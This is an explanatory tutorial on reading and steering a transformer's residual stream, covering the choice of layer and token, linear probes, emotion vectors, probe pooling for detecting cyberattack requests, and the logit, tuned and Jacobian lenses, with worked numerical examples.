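# Reading and changing a transformer's residual stream: the method, the choice of layer and token, and the limits

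## The residual stream, its layers and its token positions

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of short units called tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To do this, it keeps one vector (a long list of numbers) for each token of the text and adds to that vector step by step. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Anyone who has the model's weights can record the stream at every step and change it while the model runs. This makes the stream convenient for studying what a model represents and testing what drives its output. Both are part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

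Much of the vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They experimented on toy models with at most two layers, but their account of the residual stream also applies to large models.

### One token's way through the model

Take the prompt "The capital of France is", and suppose for simplicity that every word is one token. Follow the last one, "is".

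The model first looks up the token's vector in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector per vocabulary item. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at this token position. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. At this point it contains no information about France or capitals.

A layer here means one transformer block, which consists of an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). GPT-3 has 96 layers.

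Attention moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head gives every available position a weight, with the weights summing to 1. Write x(j) for the stream at position j, A(i, j) for the weight that a head at position i gives to position j, and W_V and W_O for two matrices that the head acquired in training. The head then adds this to the stream at position i:

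W_O · Σ_j A(i, j) · W_V · x(j)

A head at "is" that puts most of its weight on "France" therefore copies information from the stream at "France" into the stream at "is". The weights A determine where the information comes from, and the product W_O·W_V determines what is copied and in what form. Elhage and colleagues treat these as separable questions about any head.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream at that position by a matrix to get a longer list of values, typically four times as many as the stream has entries, and passes these through a nonlinear function. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's size, and adds it to the stream. The values in the middle are the model's neurons.

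After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by an output matrix, also called the unembedding. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the model predicts well, "Paris" is among the most probable tokens.

With no layers, the same model would pass the embedding straight to the output matrix. It could use only the present token, so it could learn only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a real model, all information about other tokens in the context arrives through attention. The vector at "is" twenty layers up is therefore a poor candidate for "the model's representation of the word *is*". Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream" to the older name "embedding" partly because they believe that the stream at one position often uses part of its space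 for information about other tokens.

### The stream as a sum

Neither attention nor the MLP replaces the stream. Each adds its output to what is already there. Write e(i) for the embedding at position i, and a(k, i) and m(k, i) for what the attention and the MLP of layer k add at that position. After ℓ layers the stream is

x(ℓ, i) = e(i) + a(1, i) + m(1, i) + a(2, i) + m(2, i) + … + a(ℓ, i) + m(ℓ, i)

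An activation is the value x(ℓ, i) for one input at one layer and one token position. Interpretability researchers say that a block "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream's value by a matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds to that value.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to layer 20 still contains the term that layer 3 wrote, as well as the one from layer 19. Elhage and colleagues describe this link between layers with "virtual weights". If an early layer writes through a matrix W_out and a later one reads through W_in, the product W_in·W_out describes how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. The output matrix is also linear, so once the scale of the final normalisation (discussed below) is fixed, a researcher can split the logit for "Paris" into one contribution per term of the sum.

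The residual stream's additive structure also makes interventions possible. When a researcher adds a vector v to x(ℓ, i), the sum gains a term, and every later layer at that position receives an input that contains it. Akar's bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), gives a compact account of the setup and traces steering as a whole to this property.

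Writes to the residual stream are additive, but later layers compute their outputs from the altered stream through nonlinear functions, so adding 2v need not have twice the effect of adding v. A later layer can also remove the added term by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in some MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which would delete whatever activated them.

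A model probably uses some neurons to delete information because the residual stream has limited space. If each MLP has four neurons per stream dimension, the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. All of these neurons write to the same vector, and the same number in the last 25 layers read from it. Elhage and colleagues call such a vector a bottleneck activation. They expected it to be unusually hard to interpret and preferred to study the connections between layers, whereas work on steering reads the vector directly.

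### The grid of layers and token positions

For one input, the activations form a grid with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. A 200-token prompt in a 96-layer model gives 200 columns and 97 rows, counting the embeddings as a row, for a total of 19,400 vectors. Anyone who reports "the activation" has chosen one of these vectors, and both its layer and its token position are needed to identify it.

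The cells do not all influence one another. GPT-type language models, known as decoder-only transformers, use causal attention, so a head at position i can attend only to position i and earlier ones. For the activation at "France" after layer 2 of a four-layer model, the table marks which cells can feed into it and which ones it can affect.

| | The | capital | of | France | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
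| after layer 4 | – | – | – | affected | affected |
| after layer 3 | – | – | – | affected | affected |
| after layer 2 | – | – | – | **chosen cell** | – |
| after layer 1 | feeds in | feeds in | feeds in | feeds in | – |
| embedding | feeds in | feeds in | feeds in | feeds in | – |

Influence runs upward, or upward and to the right. It never runs sideways within a row, because layer 3 at "is" takes its input from the row below. (Published formulas differ on a detail here. Akar writes attention as running over earlier positions only, while Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, include the position itself. The second version is the accurate one for ordinary decoder-only models.)

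Several things follow that matter to anyone planning a study:

- Overwriting the top row at "France" cannot change the prediction after "is". No attention remains above it to carry the change across. An edit at an early position has to come at a layer low enough for later heads to pick it up.
- The activation at "capital" contains nothing about France, at any layer. Only the last column can draw on the entire prompt, which is one reason why researchers so often read there.
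- When the model writes its reply, each new token adds a column on the right, and the old columns keep their values. An activation from the end of the prompt is therefore the same whatever reply the model goes on to produce.

When a model has been trained for conversation, the software wraps the user's text in a chat template, a fixed pattern of extra tokens that marks where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. The user's last word may be followed by an end-of-turn marker, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and a line break. These template tokens are the same for every prompt, but they have their own columns in the grid, and attention can move information about the request into those columns. The last prompt token, the one right before the reply, is usually a template token rather than part of the user's text.

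"The last token" can therefore mean the user's final word or the final template token, several positions later. The number of template tokens differs between models, and Akar notes that this can change which position works best for extracting a steering vector. A negative index such as −2 is also ambiguous. When Akar builds a vector for answering in German, he reads the second-to-last token of a text that already includes the response, so −2 falls at the end of the answer rather than the prompt.

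Choosing where to read the residual stream involves two choices, a token position and a layer. The usual reading point is at or near the end of the prompt, at a layer before the last one. Descriptions sometimes shorten this to "a layer before the final prompt token", which confuses the two choices, because every token position has all the layers. In a 28-layer model, for example, a study might read at the last prompt token, after layer 16. It could move to the previous token and stay at layer 16, or move to layer 15 and stay at the last token. The two choices have separate justifications, so a study can get one right and the other wrong.

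### Concepts as directions

A cell's activation might contain 4,096 numbers, but any one of them probably means nothing by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged basis. Setting normalisation aside, as they do, one could rotate the vector space and rotate every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it to match. The model would behave exactly as before, although every coordinate would hold a different number. Rotating the MLP neurons' activations would change the result, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

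Researchers look for a direction, a vector v in activation space that they take to stand for a concept such as "this text is in German". To measure how strongly the concept is present in an activation x, they take the dot product v · x. To strengthen the concept, they replace x with x + αv, where α is positive. A negative α weakens it. A simple way to find v is to subtract the average activation over examples without the concept from the average over examples with it.

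The linear representation hypothesis holds that human-interpretable concepts are represented as directions in the residual stream. Older word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector, show a similar structure. In them, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the one for "queen". The architecture also makes the hypothesis plausible, because every block starts by multiplying the stream by a matrix, which amounts to taking dot products with a set of directions.

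The linear picture is still a hypothesis. The architecture does not require a concept like "German" to have its own direction, and what a block does after its first multiplication is nonlinear. Akar says that he adopts the linear picture as an assumption. There are also signs that some concepts need more than one direction. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, discussed work on vision models in which the concept of a rabbit takes up a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Projecting onto just one of those dimensions would measure only part of the concept.

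Even if v · x tracks a concept, adding v to x may not change the model's behaviour in the matching way, so the effect of adding v needs to be tested in a separate experiment.

How many directions can one vector hold? A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for exactly 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model plausibly represents far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is the proposal that models do it anyway, with directions that are not quite perpendicular. The price is interference. Let two concepts have unit-length directions v₁ and v₂ and be present with strengths c₁ and c₂, so that x = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂. Measuring the first gives

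v₁ · x = c₁ + c₂ (v₁ · v₂)

and the last term is contamination from the second. Squeeze three directions into a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each pair has a dot product of −0.5: a concept that is fully absent gets a reading of −0.5 whenever one of its neighbours is present at strength 1. A model can live with this if the concepts seldom occur together. In toy models, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), the most frequent and important features get dimensions to themselves, while the long tail of rarer ones shares.

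The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes two terms that are often confused. Superposition means that there are more linear features than dimensions. It is one possible explanation of polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron responds to seemingly unrelated things.

In October 2026, Cammarata challenged that explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay that he labels a working hypothesis. He argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition, and estimated from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported that an OpenAI employee thought this might go down as "a major moment in scientific history", while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that anyone could guarantee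 a complete picture of what a neuron does. In Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. The neurons they study are the hidden units of MLPs, not coordinates of the residual stream.

Even if the dispute ended with nearly every neuron shown to have one clear function, the residual stream would still be crowded, because far more neurons write into it than it has dimensions. Balsam himself expects the stream and the MLPs to need different tools.

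### Numbering, normalisation and length

The same layer number can refer to different points in the residual stream in different studies. The stream can be recorded before a block, between its attention and its MLP, or after the MLP, and authors choose differently. They also number layers differently. Dang and Ngo number the embedding 1, so their activation 14 is the input to the 14th block and comes after 13 blocks. If the embedding is numbered 0, activation 14 comes after 14 blocks. If code counts blocks from 0 and records their outputs, activation 14 comes after 15 blocks. In his thesis, Akar introduces his vector as the one "after layer ℓ", but within a few lines his formula feeds it into layer ℓ.

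An error of one layer may not matter to a broad claim about "the middle of the model", since the residual stream at neighbouring layers differs only by what one block added. But it can matter to someone reproducing a result at a particular layer, who could end up editing the stream before a block has run instead of after, or the reverse.

Raw layer numbers are also hard to compare between models. Depth in this field means the layer number as a fraction of the total number of layers. Akar picks layers towards the middle and later part of each model, including layer 14 in both Gemma-2-2B-it, which has 26 layers, and Qwen3-4B, which has 36. Layer 14 is at a depth of 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen.

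The formulas above leave out normalisation, as Elhage and colleagues and Akar do for clarity. In a typical current model, each attention part and each MLP receives a normalised copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size, and the model normalises once more before the output matrix. The stream itself is not rescaled and keeps accumulating the outputs of these parts. Anyone who saves activations therefore has to state whether they saved the raw stream or the normalised copy, because a classifier trained on one will generally not work on the other.

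Rescaling also makes a block respond mainly to the direction of the stream and hardly to its length. Length still matters for interventions, because it determines how far an added vector turns the activation. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation of length 20 turns the activation by about 27 degrees, while adding it at right angles to an activation of length 200 turns it by about 3 degrees. Activations tend to get longer in later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Dang and Ngo found that activation length grew rapidly in the early layers, was stable in the middle and rose steeply near the output. A steering strength of α = 10 therefore turns the activation by different amounts at layer 5 and layer 25, and comparing the two layers fairly requires scaling α to the typical activation length at each.

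## Building a probe that reads a concept from activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. To train one, a researcher runs the model on texts with known labels, saves the activations at one layer and token position, and fits the classifier to them without changing the model. If the probe then predicts the labels of new texts, the information is decodable at that layer and position. Most probes are linear, meaning they take the dot product of the activation with a direction and compare the result with a threshold.

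The procedure has six steps: state the concept, write contrasting inputs, record activations, fit a direction, set a threshold, and test on held-out data.

### Stating the concept and writing the inputs

The concept must be specific enough to label examples with. For instance, people can label answers by whether they favour the near or the distant future, but they can't build a dataset from a question as broad as "Does the model represent time?" Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, built a probe for the distinction between near and distant future in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 36 layers and a 2,560-dimensional residual stream.

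Their inputs came in pairs with the same question but different answers. In one pair, the question was what an organisation should focus on, and the answers were "firefighting and troubleshooting" and "culture-building and capability development". Because both texts contain the same question, it contributes about equally to the activations in the two classes.

The answers in each pair should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. In one version of the dataset, they contained phrases such as "this quarter" and "20 years", so a probe could have separated them by recognising time words. The team therefore trained on a second version that avoided such words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the candidate pairs, then it and Gemini 3 Flash scored each pair for vocabulary, length and grammar, tone, and clarity of the contrast. Pairs that averaged below 3.5 out of 5 were revised or removed.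 This check is weak in one respect, because Sonnet graded pairs it had written, and the paper lists the lack of human validation of its labels as a limitation. A set of 300 pairs is small enough for one person to check by hand in an afternoon.

Recording the activations is easy. The team ran the model on 600 texts (300 pairs) and saved one vector per layer for each text, about 55 million numbers in total, which fit on a laptop. Choosing which token to read takes little effort but affects accuracy. The team's best accuracy rose from about 93% to 99.2% when they read from the last token of the answer instead of a template token after it.

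### Fitting the direction

The simplest method is the difference in means. With n_A activations in class A and n_B in class B, the direction is

v = (1/n_A) Σ_{x in A} x − (1/n_B) Σ_{x in B} x

Dividing v by its length |v| gives a unit direction u, and the score of an activation x is u · x.

Here is an invented example in three dimensions. Class A contains (3, 3, 0) and (5, 3, 2), with mean (4, 3, 1). Class B contains (1, −2, 2) and (1, 0, 0), with mean (1, −1, 1). The difference between the means is v = (3, 4, 0), and dividing v by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

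| Activation | Class | Score u · x |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 0) | A | 4.2 |
| (5, 3, 2) | A | 5.4 |
| (1, −2, 2) | B | −1.0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | B | 0.6 |
| (2, 2, 5) | new | 2.8 |

The average score is 4.8 in class A and −0.2 in class B. The midpoint, 2.3, is a natural threshold. The new activation scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8, so the probe labels it A. A linear probe labels any vector, even one very unlike its training examples. Here the third coordinate, 5, is far outside the training range, but it doesn't affect the score because the class means are equal on that coordinate.

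Logistic regression finds a direction by optimisation. It turns the score into a probability that x belongs to class A,

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

and looks for the weights w and the offset b that make the following quantity as small as possible, where y is 1 for class A and 0 for class B:

−Σ [ y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)) ] + (λ/2) |w|²

The sum is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. The last term, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights.

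On the four toy activations, with λ set to zero, training turns w towards (2, 3, 0), or (0.55, 0.83, 0) at unit length. This is the direction from (1, 0, 0) to (3, 3, 0), the two closest members of opposite classes. Examples far from the boundary hardly influence this direction, whereas a difference in means weights every example equally. Without the penalty, w also grows without limit, because a longer w always brings the training probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

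In this example the two methods nearly agree. They differ more when something irrelevant varies a lot within each class. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (c + n, n), where c is 1 in class A and 0 in class B, and n reflects something unrelated, such as how formal the text is. The class means differ by (1, 0), so the difference-in-means score is c + n, and a large n can obscure c. Logistic regression can find a direction close to (1, −1), which subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel n, leaving c as the score.

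Logistic regression is the better choice for detecting a concept accurately, given enough examples. The difference in means is better when there are few examples, because it has nothing to tune, or when the researcher wants to add the direction to an activation later. In the example, the actual change from class B to class A is (1, 0), so adding (1, −1) would also shift the formality coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept.

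Researchers should therefore state exactly which vector they used. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe their steering vector in one appendix as the difference between the two class means and elsewhere as the direction of the logistic probe, which are generally different vectors.

### Scaling the features

The penalty in logistic regression makes the units of the coordinates matter. If one coordinate of the residual stream typically varies by 0.1 and another by 10, the first needs a weight 100 times as large to have the same influence on the score, and the penalty discourages exactly that. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore standardised each coordinate k before fitting, replacing x_k with

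z_k = (x_k − μ_k) / s_k

where μ_k and s_k are the mean and standard deviation of that coordinate. They computed both from the training data alone and applied the same values to the test data. Computing them from all the data would let information about the test set into the fit.

The μ and s values become part of the probe, and the same saved values have to be used when applying it to a new dataset. To give a direction in the original activation space, each weight w_k has to be divided by s_k. The fitted classifier's weights give a direction in the rescaled space, and copying them unchanged gives a different direction in the original space.

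### Setting the threshold

The midpoint between the class averages is a sensible threshold if both kinds of error are equally bad and the classes are about equally common and equally spread out. Logistic regression also has a default threshold, p = 0.5. In real use, these conditions often don't hold.

Suppose a probe detects requests for help with cyberattacks, which make up one request in 10,000. It catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of all other requests. Out of a million requests, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 9,999, or about 111 false alarms for each real attack caught. A higher threshold would miss more attacks but might still be the better choice. In the toy example, raising the threshold from 2.3 to 3.5 would leave all four training activations correctly labelled and move the new one to class B.

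In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on a validation set, which is labelled data kept apart from the training and test data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity 2. The weights reflect a policy about which mistakes are tolerable, and a different policy would give the same probe a different threshold and different error rates.

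### Testing on held-out data

The linear probe in the temporal-preference study had 2,560 weights and was trained on 480 activations, from 80% of the study's 300 pairs. In a 2,560-dimensional space, a plane can perfectly separate 480 points under almost any labelling, even a random one, so high training accuracy is not evidence that the probe reads the concept. The only evidence is its accuracy on the remaining 60 pairs, which gave 120 test activations. At the best layer, the probe classified 99.2% of these correctly, which means it made one mistake.

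Inputs with a common origin should generally stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, whether they share a question, a story topic or a long conversation that supplied many token positions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues split their 600 texts by pair, so that both answers to a question fell on the same side. Had they split the texts at random, many test texts would have shared a question with a training text, and they were concerned that the probe could use that question as a shortcut. In this dataset, sharing questions could just as easily lower the score, because the two answers to a question have opposite labels, and a probe that had memorised the question from one answer would tend to get the other one wrong. Inflated scores are more likely where related texts have the same label, as with several paraphrases of one statement. In either case, a random split no longer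 measures how the probe does on a new question.

The team then tested the probe on the dataset with explicit time words, without retraining it, and its accuracy stayed above 95% at the best layer. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%. These results are good evidence that the probe picked up something more general than the vocabulary of its training set. They are weaker evidence that it needed the model's later processing to do so, since accuracy was already about 80% at the first layer.

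The fit depended on the labels. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without using labels, did not separate short-term from long-term answers along its top two directions. A concept can be easy to decode even if it accounts for very little of the variation among activations.

### A full recipe: emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues applied the same method on a larger scale. They computed a direction for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used differences in means throughout, and took the most care in preparing the inputs and cleaning up the vectors afterwards.

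The model wrote the training texts itself. For each emotion and each of 100 topics, it wrote 12 stories, each about a paragraph long, in which a character feels that emotion. It wrote 205,200 stories in total. The topics were everyday situations, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence or a chef who gets a harsh review.

Using the same topics for every emotion keeps differences in subject matter out of the emotion vectors. If only the "desperate" stories had mentioned evictions, the "desperate" vector would have partly represented eviction. Averaging over 12 stories per topic, some in first person and some in third, reduces the influence of any one plot or phrasing.

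The prompt also told the model to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting, without using the emotion word or any direct synonym. Otherwise, a word such as "angry" would have been the easiest thing for the vector to detect. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that they conveyed the intended emotion.

They then recorded the residual stream at every token of each story from the 50th onwards and averaged over those tokens. The opening of a story may not yet contain any sign of the emotion, and including it would dilute the average with text that has the label but not the content. (The 50th token is a rule of thumb, and a story could of course reveal its emotion sooner or later than that.)

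Write μ_e for the average over all stories about emotion e. The next step subtracts the average over all 171 emotions:

v_e = μ_e − (1/171) Σ_{e′} μ_{e′}

Much of each μ_e has nothing to do with e, because all the texts are short English stories by the same model about people in the same situations. The subtraction removes what the means share. Apart from a constant factor of 170/171, the result is the difference in means between emotion e and the other 170. A score of zero therefore means no more of this emotion than the average across the list, rather than "no emotion", and the meaning of each vector depends somewhat on which other words are on the list.

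Some unrelated variation survived this. The researchers had the model write emotionless dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, on matters such as code, facts and practical tasks, with even pleasantries forbidden. They found the principal components of the activations on these dialogues and took as many as were needed to explain 50% of the variance. With unit-length components u_1, …, u_m, they removed each one from the vector:

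v′_e = v_e − Σ_i (u_i · v_e) u_i

Directions along which emotionless text varies strongly probably represent something other than emotion, such as format or topic. If neutral text in the toy example varied mainly along the first coordinate, this step would turn (3, 4, 0) into (0, 4, 0). The 50% cut-off is a judgement call, and the step could also delete part of an emotion that lies along one of these directions. It seems to have mattered little here, since Sofroniew and colleagues report that it smoothed out some of the token-to-token fluctuation and that their qualitative findings also held for the raw vectors.

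To test the vectors on something other than stories, the researchers wrote twelve user messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from someone whose dog had died that morning. They measured activations just before the assistant's reply. The vectors matched the intended emotions well, but the "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, including one about a break-in. The researchers attributed this to the assistant's tendency to respond with empathy. If they are right, the vectors can reflect the coming reply as well as the user's situation. In another test, they changed only a number in the message, such as the dose of Tylenol a user reports having taken, and the emotion scores shifted with the danger.

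The vectors have no threshold. The researchers used the scores as graded measurements and compared them across texts. That is enough to test whether the "afraid" score rises with the dose, but an alarm would need a threshold.

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) built emotion probes from human labels. They took Reddit comments that several annotators had sorted into emotion categories and asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in each. They kept each model's activations for the comments it classified correctly. They then fitted an L2-regularised logistic regression for every pair of emotions, training on 80% of the data and testing on the rest.

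Real comments can fall into classes of unequal size, a problem that generated stories avoid. In Gemma the classes ranged from 101 to 2,212 comments. A probe separating the largest class from the smallest could reach 96% accuracy by always predicting the larger one, so Choi and Weber discarded comments from the larger class until both were the same size. This can leave a small test set. Two classes of 101 comments leave about 40 for testing, so one mistake changes the accuracy by 2.5 points.

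Average test accuracy across pairs stayed above 90% in all of Gemma's layers, while in Mistral it ranged from about 55% to 89% across layers. The probes used only comments whose emotion the model had named correctly, about 19% of comments for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. These comments were easier for each model, so the selection inflates the accuracies.

### One token or all of them

The temporal-preference probe reads one token, while Choi and Weber average the activations over the whole input. A one-token probe computes w · x_t at a fixed position t, so it depends on the model's attention to move the relevant information there. A pooled probe combines information from every position, which suits inputs where the important passage could be anywhere, but the rule for combining positions then matters as much as the direction w.

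Kramár and colleagues compared several such rules on the problem of detecting cyberattack requests from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash at a middle layer. For a prompt of n tokens with activations x_1, …, x_n, the simplest is the mean:

f = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j

For a linear probe it makes no difference whether one averages the scores or the activations. It does for the other designs, which first pass each activation through a small MLP to get a vector y_j. An attention probe then learns where to look as well as what to look for. Each of its heads h has a query vector q_h, which determines the weight of each token, and a value vector v_h, which determines its score:

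f = Σ_h [ Σ_j exp(q_h · y_j) (v_h · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h · y_j) ]

A maximum probe, which the paper calls MultiMax, keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Two other designs combine averaging with taking the maximum. One computes an exponential moving average of a linear probe's scores, giving each new token a weight of one half, and outputs the highest value the average reaches. The other, the "max of rolling means" probe, computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and outputs the highest of these averages.

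The team trained these probes on short prompts and tested them on both short and very long ones. The long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. The long attacks contained a harmful request somewhere in similar material. The last column of the table shows the error across all nine test sets, with the same weighting used for the threshold.

| Probe | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Weighted test error |
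|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear, maximum of moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Max of rolling means | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |

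The mean probe missed almost every long attack because the many harmless tokens outweighed the few harmful ones in the average. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is about −0.999, which is too close to −1 for any threshold to separate the two reliably.

Long prompts dilute attention weights in a similar way. Suppose q · y is 10 higher for one token than for each of the others. That token gets about 96% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt and about 2% in a 900,000-token prompt. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe missed 88% of the attacks on long prompts and raised no false alarms. This is the opposite of the overtriggering they describe as its weakness on such prompts.

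Taking the maximum score across tokens avoids diluting the signal from a harmful passage, but it lets any single token cause a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, but MultiMax's false-alarm rate in the table still rises from 0.3% on short prompts to 7.76% on long ones. The rolling-means probe reduces both problems because a harmful passage is weighted only against its neighbours, and one odd token has less influence when it shares a window with nine others.

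In the last row, the attention probe did well on long prompts once its training data included some, so its failure came from combining that design with short training texts. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues found ordinary attention probes highly effective for datasets where the training and test texts are of the same kind.

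Their comparison does not include a one-token probe, so it cannot show whether pooling is worthwhile. It also does not identify a single best pooling rule. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Under that procedure, the rolling-means probe reliably beat the two linear probes, the attention probe trained only on short prompts, and MultiMax. It did not clearly beat a version of itself that takes the maximum over single tokens at test time, or a probe found by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's automated program search.

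## Translating activations into words

A probe detects only the concept that its labels describe. Other methods turn an activation into words without needing a labelled concept, and the researcher reads the words to see what the activation might contain. The older methods reuse the model's output matrix, which already converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The newest methods train a second language model to describe the activation in sentences.

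### The logit lens and the tuned lens

In 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposed applying the output matrix before the model has finished. The logit lens takes the activation x from layer ℓ, normalises it and multiplies it by the output matrix W_U, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

logit lens(x) = softmax(W_U · norm(x))

This gives a probability for every token, and the researcher reads the top few at each layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried the lens on a question with the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate step "Mars". The lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, and fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below a depth of 58%.

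The logit lens fails in early layers because the output matrix fits the format of the final layer. Near the end of the model, few blocks are left to change the stream, so the activation is already close to its final form. Earlier layers may store the same information in other directions. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the output matrix takes the score of "Paris" from the first coordinate and the score of "Rome" from the second. A middle layer stores Paris as (0, 2), and the later layers swap the two coordinates, so the final vector is (2, 0) and the model outputs "Paris". The logit lens would give "Rome" at the middle layer because it skips the swap.

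The tuned lens, from 2023, corrects for this with a learned matrix A_ℓ and offset b_ℓ for each layer:

tuned lens(x) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ x + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the result matches the model's actual output as closely as possible. It needs text but no labels. In the toy model, training could produce a map that swaps the two coordinates.

Of the lenses that Gurnee and colleagues compared, the tuned lens predicted the model's output best at every depth, which made it worse at showing intermediate steps. On the Mars question, it gave "red" from 38% depth onwards. If an activation contains enough clues to guess the answer, training favours a map that outputs the answer, even if the model has so far computed only "Mars". In roughly the first third of the layers, the map hardly used the activation. When the team removed the offset b_ℓ, the output became nearly identical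 to the logit lens's, so the tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens in those layers came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

The logit lens remained in wide use. Wendler and colleagues, for example, used it to decode English words from the middle layers of models that were processing other languages. The lens also works on directions. Multiplying a probe's direction by the output matrix gives the tokens that the direction promotes, which is a quick check on what the probe detects.

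### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the trained map with one they computed from the model's gradients. Changing one coordinate of the activation at layer ℓ and position t slightly changes the final stream at position t and at later positions. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. Its entry in row i and column k is the change in coordinate i of the final stream per unit change in coordinate k of the activation. In the toy model, this matrix swaps the two coordinates, so it turns (0, 2) into (2, 0) and gives "Paris".

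The layers of a real model are nonlinear, so the Jacobian differs from text to text. The Jacobian lens uses an average:

J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and texts of ∂x(final, t′) / ∂x(ℓ, t)

Jacobian lens(x) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ x))

With the identity matrix in place of J_ℓ, this is the logit lens again.

Averaging over many texts separates what an activation generally makes the model likely to say from its effect in one context. In a question about how many legs a spider has, pushing the activation towards "spider" makes "8" more likely. Across a thousand unrelated texts, the same push should mostly favour "spider" and related words. The activation therefore tends to make the model say the tokens that rank high in the lens, either immediately or later.

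Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. Each text needs one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) per dimension of the stream, or about 4.1 million passes in total for a stream with 4,096 dimensions. The lens beat the two older ones with only ten texts, so about 41,000 passes can be enough for a small study. Once the lens has been computed, applying it takes only one matrix multiplication per activation. The formula differentiates the final stream, but the lens they used for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops one block earlier. Including the last block sometimes added noisy tokens.

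The Jacobian lens's top token can be unrelated to the next token. In one experiment, the team told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top token was "orange" at a range of layers. It became "edly", the rest of the word, only in the last few layers. Through most of the model, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

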